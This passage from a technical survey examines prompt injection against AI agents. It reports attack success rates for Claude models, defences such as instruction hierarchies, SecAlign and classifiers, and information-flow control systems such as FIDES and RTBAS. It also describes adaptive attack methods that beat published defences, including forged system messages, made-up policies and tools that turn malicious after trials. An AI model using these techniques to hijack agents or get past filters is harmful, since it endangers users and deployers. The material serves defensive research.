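| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.30% → 0.09% |
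| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
| Desktop | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browser | 2.64% → 0% | 6.04% → 0.09% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

These rates are for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic replaced with a newer version on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

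The order of the surfaces has reversed since February. Coding, where no attack on Opus 4.6 had worked, is now by far the weakest surface, while on the desktop only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The two coding rows of the table use the same models and 40 scenarios and differ only in the attacker. Changing the attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, so February's 0% may have reflected the limits of the attacker more than the strength of the model.

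Anthropic argues that the stronger Shade represents a "highly permissive threat model". Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it was tested on, with many attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and they risk being detected if they keep trying. This is a fair objection to treating 91% as a forecast, but it is weaker for agents whose set-up is public. Some of the GitHub attackers Nakibly and Babo found had read the target's configuration, so they could have practised on a copy of its agent. Anthropic itself plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding benchmark.

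### Which model actually answers

The rise in attack success for Opus 5 with the earlier attacker, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, has a different cause. Anthropic's newest models come with classifiers that look for signs of dangerous work, such as hacking. When a classifier flags something, an older model answers instead of the one the user chose. The September tests were the first to include this fallback on every surface.

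Attacks on coding agents often look like hacking, so they often triggered the classifier. With the earlier attacker, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the coding requests meant for Fable 5.1 and 57% of those meant for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in this test, and its attack success rate was unchanged from July. This suggests that the attacker had not improved and that the fallback explains most of the rise in Opus 5's rate.

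In every successful coding attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 was the model that handled the request. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and roughly nine out of ten of those attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

That zero probably overstates Fable 5.1's resistance to attack. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks, so the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. The stronger attacker did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 when those models answered the requests themselves.

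The fallback to the older model mattered more in the browser test than on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the browser test, it occurred in 16% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark it made no difference, with success rates of 0.06% for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. In the meantime, a safeguard against users who want to misuse the model can make it easier for a third party to hijack the user's agent. Deployers therefore need the attack success rate for the whole product, including whichever model answers when a classifier reacts.

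### The rates with safeguards on

Anthropic ran the browser tests in Claude Cowork, which always runs the probes, so the rates without safeguards don't apply to Cowork users. With auto mode also on, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in September succeeded, nor did any against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The one success against Fable 5 came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

A score of zero in 110 scenarios is a good result but limited evidence. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the result would be consistent with ten attempts per task succeeding on up to 2.7% of them (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The red-teamers also developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so this is closer to a static test than the Shade tests are.

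The probes also help more on some surfaces than on others. In July they cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but by only 28% on the desktop, where the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. They made no difference for Fable 5.1 on the desktop, but only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded there, so there was little to prevent.

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped most attempts but protected few scenarios. For Fable 5.1, they cut the success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. For Opus 5, the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. About one attempt in five or six succeeded, so an attacker who can keep trying would usually need far fewer than 200.

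## Can a model be trained to discount untrusted text?

The rates in those tests reflect two kinds of protection. Anthropic trained the models to disregard planted instructions and added classifiers that check what an agent reads or is about to do. Other developers use the same two approaches. Both need some signal that separates a planted instruction from a genuine one, and an attacker who can imitate or avoid that signal has a good chance of getting through.

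### Ranking instructions by source

A model trained on an instruction hierarchy uses the role tag of a message to decide whose instructions win. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's ranking, which puts system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. Each role's instructions leave some set of acceptable responses, *C*ᵢ. Starting from *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, the model goes down the ranks and narrows the set where it can:

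*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The model therefore obeys a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule is too permissive for agents. An instruction in the supplier's email to forward the mailbox doesn't conflict with the bookkeeper's request to pay the invoice, since the assistant could do both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this problem by giving tool output no authority.

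To teach the ranking, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Each exercise contained a high-ranked instruction, such as to keep a PIN secret, and an empty slot for a low-ranked message. A second model wrote an attack for the slot, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program then scored the response. Some exercises penalised refusing harmless requests, because a model can pass many tests about secrets by refusing to discuss passwords.

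Afterwards, 127 paid testers attacked the models, usually competing for a $510 bounty. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own replies. The assignments came from the same family of exercises as the training, so the improvement may be smaller for an email assistant that someone tries to hijack. The trained model also resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal collection of agent injections, up from 44%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks.

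All of this depends on the surrounding software applying the right tags. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also teach models to trust system and user messages, because the responses in those data usually follow them. It warns that if the software puts a stranger's text under a privileged tag, this training gives the text more influence.

Role tags are also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with all data and tool outputs at the bottom, so a company wiki and an anonymous forum post have the same rank. Splitting the bottom level in two would increase the number of pairs whose order the model has to learn from 10 to 15.

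### A separate channel for data

StruQ and SecAlign are training methods that teach a model to ignore every instruction in a channel reserved for data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe an improved version:

1. The application puts the user's request in one message and the untrusted text in another, which has its own tag. A well-written software library prevents the text from breaking out of its message.
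2. For training, the researchers take an ordinary request with its data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette". They plant a second request in the data, asking about the origins of yoga.
3. The model's answer to the clean version, a recipe, becomes the preferred response. Its answer to the planted request becomes the rejected one.
4. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

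The original *SecAlign* (2024) recipe put its simulated injections at the end of the data and took its sample answers from an older model. A model trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent was often the user's request. It completed 6.2% of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign varies the injection's position and uses the model's own answers, which raised task completion to 84.5%. Static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

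This training does not address the changed account number. It also makes the model less useful when the user wants it to follow a document, such as a set-up guide.

### Keeping the signs of origin

A model can discount text because of its origin only if some sign of that origin survives in the model's input. Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 of the injections they had found on real web pages. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials.

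| Format | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The errors occurred because HTML and full responses were too long for some models, so these errors account for part of the apparent resistance in the last two rows. Snapshots allow a cleaner comparison, and they still cut compliance with the injections by more than two thirds.

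Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to page structure. Markup can show that a sentence sits in a comment or an invisible element, while conversion to plain text makes it look like part of the article. The snapshot results have another possible explanation. Snapshots show the page as rendered, so some hidden injections may never have reached the model. Under either explanation, an agent is more vulnerable to injections if it converts pages to plain text before reading them.

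This favours keeping signs of where text came from, but page structure is a weak sign because the attacker often writes the page. An attacker who expects the model to distrust hidden text can put the instruction in a visible paragraph. A tag added by the agent's own software is harder to fake. Noticing an attack also isn't enough to stop it. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

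Spotlighting marks the origin of text in the prompt and requires no training. The application adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model what they mean. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Filters don't change the main model. Some are separate classifiers that read each tool result. Others are probes, usually small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Ye and colleagues used probes like these to measure role confusion. Both kinds of filter check the content for signs of an attack, regardless of who wrote it.

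When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic described a browser extension that scans all untrusted content for attacks, including hidden text and manipulated images, and changes Claude's behaviour when it finds one. Against an automated attacker that combined known techniques, these safeguards lowered the attack success rate more than switching from the older Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 did. They cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0% for Sonnet 4, and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on simulated web pages containing injections.

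An action classifier examines the tool call an agent is about to make. Forwarding a whole mailbox to an unknown address is suspicious even if the email that prompted it looked harmless. Other calls are dangerous only because of what came before them. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries an unfamiliar tool three times before relying on it. A malicious tool returns plausible results during these trials. In one example, a search tool becomes harmful only when a later call exports the results with cross-checking and citations switched off. By then the agent has some reason to trust the tool, and each message may look harmless on its own.

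The researchers built a benchmark of 1,970 episodes, pairing malicious cases with safe ones. Their classifier, VISTA-Guard, combines the proposed call with a summary of the trial calls, including warnings and identifiers that failed to match. The best version accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones. A version that saw only the final call rejected 89% of safe calls, so the trial calls mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge without special training, accepted 22% of malicious calls and rejected 80% of safe ones.

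VISTA-Guard performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of tool. It accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones, which would make an agent tiresome to use. It also relies on the tool showing some sign of malice during the trials, such as a checksum that doesn't match. A careful attacker could build a tool that shows no such sign until the trigger, and Yan and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

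### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The main evidence on how well such defences withstand attack comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model.

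Their automated attacks all work in a loop. Each round generates some attack texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. The search attack uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, while the reinforcement learning attack uses the scores to train the attacking model. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

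| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers around text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated user request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Separate data channel | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Separate data channel | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Input classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Input classifier | 71% |
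| Data Sentinel | Secret test of whether the text diverts a model | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Comparison of tool calls with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

The successful attacks show why the signals failed. One attack on sandwiching presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task, so repeating the task did not discredit them. Many attacks on the trained models imitated system messages. An attack that got past the Protect AI detector read like office procedure, citing a made-up company policy that required deleting a certain file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch that attack would also flag a lot of genuine office mail.

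On a subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke every scenario. An earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed eight defences more than half the time.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback from the target. For detectors, the feedback included the confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The tests differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Filters still have some use. Most of the injections people have found on the public web are crude, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that none of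 these defences should be relied on alone where a determined attacker has time to practise.

### Training against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks fails because the model learns to resist only those attacks. They said developers would have to search during training for new attacks against the current version of the model. Developers did this on a large scale in 2026.

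Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, search up to 240 candidate attacks for each training example and train on the strongest. They also correct a flaw in the older training objective, which held the model close to its undefended version even on injected text, where the undefended version misbehaves. The new objective uses a different reference:

π_reference(*y* | injected text) = π_undefended(*y* | clean text)

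Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives response *y* to input *x*. The model should respond to an input containing an injection as the undefended model would respond to the same input without the injection.

They then ran the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model lost no noticeable utility on nine benchmarks. The highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, a large improvement over 2025. But all three attacks were automated, and human contestants had beaten the automated search in the earlier study.

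*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model and its targets together. The attacker gets a reward for each hijack, and the targets get one for resisting while still finishing their task. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can practise on the target before submitting an attack. In scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. In one attack, it wrote a fake search result that imitated the target's reasoning, and the target continued that reasoning as if it were its own.

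OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model so far, though Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved". On an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol almost as often as against GPT-5.5. Possible reasons are that OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 against earlier versions of GPT-Red, and that human contestants write different attacks from GPT-Red's.

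Claude's results also depend heavily on the attacker, as Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker showed. Training has made attacks much harder, and an attacker with only a few attempts will now usually fail against the best models. The 2025 conclusion still largely holds for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent.

### Turning caution up or down

An operator who can't make a model safe everywhere might at least want it to be more careful on the open web than on a sealed test machine. Most of these defences have a setting that could do this.

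| Method | Signal | How to make it stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Role tag | Put more text under the lowest tag; finer ranks need retraining |
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | Mark more text as untrusted |
| StruQ, SecAlign | Data channel | Send more text through the channel, or strengthen the trained component |
| Probes, input classifiers | Signs of an attack in the content | Flag text at a lower level of suspicion |
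| Action classifiers | The proposed call, sometimes with its history | Block calls at a lower level of risk |

Meta-SecAlign stores its training as an add-on to the model's weights, whose strength an operator can vary without retraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, instead train five special tokens, which a developer puts in front of the input when security matters and otherwise leaves out. Across four small models, the tokens reduced the success rate of optimised attacks from 95.2% to 48.8%, so the models remain highly vulnerable even with the tokens in place.

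*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust how strongly different passages influence a model. The method multiplies a privileged passage's contribution inside the model by 1 + γ₊ and a conflicting passage's by 1 − γ₋. In tests where a user's instruction contradicted the system message, this raised the rate at which models obeyed the system message from less than 18% to as much as 92%. But the operator needs access to the model's internals and has to know which passages conflict, which is often difficult to determine in a real attack.

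For action classifiers, Yan and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. If a classifier accepts *A*% of malicious calls and rejects *R*% of safe ones, its score is

100 − (ρ + ½)*A* − 1.5*R*

with a minimum of zero. The operator chooses ρ, the relative cost of letting an attack through, and sets the blocking threshold that gives the best score. A higher ρ would suit an agent that can make payments.

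Meta-SecAlign at full strength lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight utility benchmarks, so there is little reason to weaken it on an intranet, except for tasks where the agent should follow instructions in documents. Making a classifier stricter blocks more legitimate work, so there is more reason to vary its setting with the environment.

Learned defences can also take longer to update when a new attack appears. Google can tighten fixed rules, such as those for links and chains of tool calls, by changing a configuration, but its learned defences need new examples and retraining (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

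None of the experiments above tested the simpler approach of telling a model whether it was in a sandbox, on an intranet or on the open web, then measuring whether its caution changed. Related results suggest that a sentence in the prompt would have a limited effect. When Zeng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message, obedience in one comparison rose only from 6.6% to 10.8% in a small model and from 4.9% to 31.7% in a larger one. Guo and colleagues found that extra safeguards such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but most did little for the trained version and some made it less robust.

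Even if telling the model how hostile its environment is worked, attackers could forge that information. For example, a web page could claim to be part of an internal test. A threshold or a setting in the model's weights avoids this problem because no text the agent reads can change it.

None of these settings identifies which text the model should distrust. *Meta-SecAlign* and *SecPO* both assume that the application already knows and has put the text in the right channel. That is easy for a page fetched from the open web, but much harder for a customer record with several authors or for another model's summary of that record.

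## How can a system track where data came from and limit what it influences?

A model may summarize a customer record in its own words and still pass on what a stranger wrote. Ordinary programs have a similar problem with values they compute from other values. Dorothy Denning gave the classical answer in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts among the foundations of research on tracing agents. In Denning's model, every piece of data has a label, and labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. When a program combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of its parts. A report that draws on a public document and a secret one is therefore secret, and the program may send it only to places cleared for secrets.

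Under the integrity version of this rule, anything computed from untrusted text is also untrusted. The system doesn't have to recognise an attack, because an email from outside gets the untrusted label whether it contains a planted instruction, a false account number or a genuine invoice.

### Labels for an agent

In the version that Costa and colleagues wrote for agents, a label is a pair (*i*, *R*). The integrity part *i* is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and *R* is the set of people who may read the data. Combining two labels, written ⊔, keeps the worse integrity and only the readers that both sets share:

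(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where *i* is T only if *i*₁ and *i*₂ are both T

*Information-flow control*, a Microsoft article for developers, illustrates reader sets with an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, which only Alex and Priya may read. Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read its reply. That set is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. The rule prevents a leak here even though there is no attacker. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

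The model computes its output from the whole conversation, so the conversation needs a label as well. It is the combination of the labels of all messages so far:

ℓ(context) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Everything the model produces next inherits this label, including its choice of tool and every argument it writes. The label on a tool's result combines the call's label with the labels of everything the tool read.

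Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential action may go ahead only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. A message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its content. The second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't stop planted text from steering the agent.

A system can also represent the integrity of data as the set of writers who could have contributed to it. When data is combined, the new set includes the possible writers of every source. A policy could then accept text that only the finance department could have written and refuse text that anyone in the company could have written. This applies the question "Who can write here?" to data with several sources.

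### Keeping untrusted text out of the conversation

Used strictly, these rules leave an agent nearly useless. After reading one outside email, it can take no consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the tools, which they call the planner. Suppose a user asks for any meeting request in the latest three emails to go into the calendar:

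1. The planner calls the mail tool, and a wrapper around the tool labels each field of the result. A sender address that mail servers have authenticated can be trusted, while the body is untrusted.
2. FIDES compares each field with the label of the conversation. It moves any field that would make the conversation's label more restrictive into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
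3. The planner sends a question about the hidden emails to a second, quarantined model: is there a meeting request? This model has no tools, and the software that generates its output permits only "yes" or "no".
4. The planner opens the answer. It is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a yes-or-no value, and a policy may tolerate that much outside influence on a calendar entry.
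5. The planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, and passes the variable's name to the calendar tool.
6. Before the tool runs, ordinary code replaces the name with the hidden content and its label, then checks the policy.

The planner can also open a variable in full, but then the whole conversation takes on the variable's label. The quarantined model comes from an earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern, which another system, CaMeL, also builds on.

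A planted instruction can still mislead the quarantined model. An instruction in an email could, for instance, make it return an empty summary. The instruction can't reach the planner unless the planner opens the text, which triggers the restrictions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack text. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner was free to open variables and carry on. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The checks cost much more in useful work for the ordinary agent, as the share of user tasks completed with no attack present shows:

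| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Some of FIDES's losses came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

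Other losses are harder to avoid. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the planner must read untrusted data before it can choose the next step, for example when the user wants it to follow instructions in a file. FIDES blocked many of these tasks by design. The yes-or-no answers of step 3 are meant for such tasks, but Costa and colleagues left them out of this test, so the figures don't measure how much they help.

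The result of zero successful attacks also depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company has no such list of attacks for its own systems.

### The invoice with labels

The bookkeeper's request to pay the supplier's invoice involves at least four pieces of data. Their labels might look like this:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
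|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Sender address, authenticated by the mail server | Trusted | Bookkeeper, sender |
| Email body, with the amount and account number | Untrusted | Bookkeeper, sender |
| Account number in the company's supplier file | Trusted | Finance department |

Suppose the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox. Under FIDES, the planner never receives that order. An ordinary agent with labels does read it, which makes its conversation untrusted, so the integrity policy blocks the forwarding call. The confidentiality policy would block it too, because the attacker isn't allowed to read everyone else's emails.

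Now suppose the email is a forged invoice with the thief's account number and no instructions. FIDES's planner has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, then passes both to the payment tool by name. The decision to pay is trusted because it comes from the bookkeeper's request, but the account number is untrusted.

If the policy requires only that the decision be trusted, the money goes to the thief. The policies that Costa and colleagues used on AgentDojo did not check arguments, so their result of zero is not evidence about false data. If the policy also requires a trusted account number, the code refuses the payment. If the email had instead ordered the assistant to pay a different account, that number would come from the same untrusted body, so the code would refuse that payment too, without having to tell the two attacks apart.

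The policy would also refuse the genuine invoice, because the label records who could have written the account number, and the real supplier is an outsider too. To get the invoice paid, the assistant has to take the account number from the supplier file and only the amount from the email. The policy could accept untrusted amounts up to a limit. A forger could then make the company overpay its real supplier, but couldn't divert the money.

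All this assumes that the supplier file deserves its trusted label. If the assistant once copied an account number from an email into the file, and the file's tool returns every entry as trusted, the number is no longer marked as untrusted. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RTBAS* that messages can lose their labels in the same way, when one tool accepts private text and another reads it back as public. Tools therefore have to store labels with the data.

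Labels in current products are coarser than this. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the server that agents use to access GitHub. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server therefore labels it as trusted. GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, can enforce policies based on these labels, but only as an experimental option.

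### Asking the user only when safety can't be shown

Some tasks need a stranger's text to determine a consequential action. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from someone else's website. Their system, RTBAS, asks the user in such cases and runs other calls on its own:

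1. Before each step, a screener marks the parts of the conversation that the step depends on. In one version the screener is a language model. In another it is a small neural network that works from attention scores, which indicate how much a model draws on each passage.
2. RTBAS combines the labels of the marked parts only.
3. It deletes every passage whose label goes beyond the combined label.
4. The agent's model chooses its tool call from what is left.
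5. If the combined label satisfies the policy for that tool, the call runs. Otherwise RTBAS asks the user.

The deletion in step 3 prevents a screener's mistake from creating a security hole. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted email, the model doesn't see it and so can't follow its instructions. The task may fail for lack of information, or the user may have to answer an unnecessary question.

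On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies. It did not track one possible injection, because the text was the user's own and had a trusted label. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention-based one. Results were worst on the Slack tasks, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many involve reading a website and acting on it. The tests had no user to confirm calls, so the system skipped any call it would have asked about. A user who approved the legitimate ones would get more done. RTBAS also roughly doubled the cost and running time of a banking task.

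Zhong and colleagues measured how often agents ask the user for approval, using 37 tasks with private data in payment, flight-booking and shopping apps. An agent that asks before every call asked needlessly in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for RTBAS with the language-model screener. In another 11%, RTBAS failed to ask when it should have and went ahead without private data that the task required. Asking less often also improves security, because people who face too many questions start approving them without reading.

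### Why taint spreads

The label of a conversation can only get more restrictive. If each item an agent reads is trusted with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that the conversation is still trusted after *n* items is

*q*ⁿ

If 95% of items are trusted, the chance that all of the first 30 are trusted is 21%. The set of permitted readers also shrinks as items are added, often until only the user is left.

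Ordinary programs suffer less from this because their code shows which values go into each result. In a language model, any word may affect any later word, so a cautious tracker has to assume that everything in the conversation influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how every piece of data ends up carrying every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Other researchers call this label creep or taint explosion. The ordinary agent's fall from 84% to 42% on AgentDojo gives some idea of how much this can hurt performance.

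*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates systems that vary in size, layout and mix of agents. Some designs lost less utility than others, but the paper concludes that design alone can't prevent the loss. The two remaining remedies are to track influence more finely, so that fewer labels spread, or to let someone remove a label.

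*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* proposed the first remedy, which is to pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the influential inputs and then regenerates the response from those alone, so the model hasn't seen the rest. This takes many extra model calls. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 for a typical set of labels, whereas RTBAS's screener needs one. Several methods from 2026 only estimate the influence and don't regenerate the response. They are more flexible, but if the estimate is wrong, tainted text can influence an action under a trusted label.

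### Copied content and influence on a decision

Untrusted text can supply an action's arguments or influence the decision to act. If the assistant copies the forged account number from the email into the payment call, a search for matching text would find it. But if the email says that the supplier will cut off deliveries unless it is paid today, the assistant might pay before the usual review, and the search would miss this influence because none of the email's words need to appear in the call.

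In FIDES, both the agent's choice of tool and the tool's arguments inherit the conversation's integrity label. The confidentiality guarantee is narrower, covering only secrets that the agent copies or rewrites into a message. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data behind those decisions. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost every visible action after the agent reads a secret.

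Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditor called NeuroTaint to find out which source actually affected which action. It covers copied content, influence on decisions, and a third route on which the text first goes into the agent's long-term memory and resurfaces days later. NeuroTaint works from the log of a finished run:

1. It draws a graph that connects each source to the tool calls and memory entries that followed, and saves the graph between sessions.
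2. For each sensitive call, it looks for content from the sources. It starts with a unique code that it added to the source text, then tries overlapping strings, and finally compares meanings to catch paraphrases.
3. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. If not, it counts the source as an influence.

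The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, in half of which untrusted content affected a sensitive call. It found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. It found 37 of the 40 flows that needed the test in step 3. It missed more flows when sources had been paraphrased several times.

FIDES did little better than chance on the same scenarios, finding 108 flows and raising 106 false alarms. The comparison is hardly fair, because FIDES is designed to block anything that might be tainted, which produces false alarms on this test. It also reported no flow in any of the 80 scenarios from four of the 20 agent frameworks, which looks more like a problem with how the researchers connected it than a limit of the method. NeuroTaint can't block anything, because it runs after the agent has finished. It is more useful for investigating an incident or finding which labels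 a stricter system attaches needlessly.

Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it, and that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Tracking shows that the email led to the payment, but not whether the email was a sufficient reason to pay.

### Measuring influence in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no taint with a quantity called geometric information flow. A model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. If you add a little random noise *U*, with variance τ, to the numbers for one passage and the probabilities of the next output word *Y* barely change, the passage has little influence on that word. The measure is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is how much you can learn about the noise from the output.

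Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation:

GIF = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Each λᵢ states how strongly the output responds to noise in one direction. They also give a computer-checked proof that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(τ)

where *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. In other words, the approximation doesn't understate the flow when the noise is very small.

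In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and obeys it. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the company's own hiring criteria 27 bits, and the rest of the input 16 bits. A rule that an applicant's text must not outweigh the criteria would catch this.

The guarantee covers only tiny disturbances of a passage, while an attacker chooses the whole passage. And in the experiments, the system ranked passages by influence instead of comparing the bits with a fixed limit, because scores from different methods aren't on a common scale.

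When used to find suspicious passages, the measure flagged nearly every attack on three benchmarks. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, then judged the flagged passages. This combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, for as little as 1/81 of the cost. The measurements can also come from a stand-in model up to 200 times smaller than the agent's own, which helps when a company rents a model whose internals it can't see.

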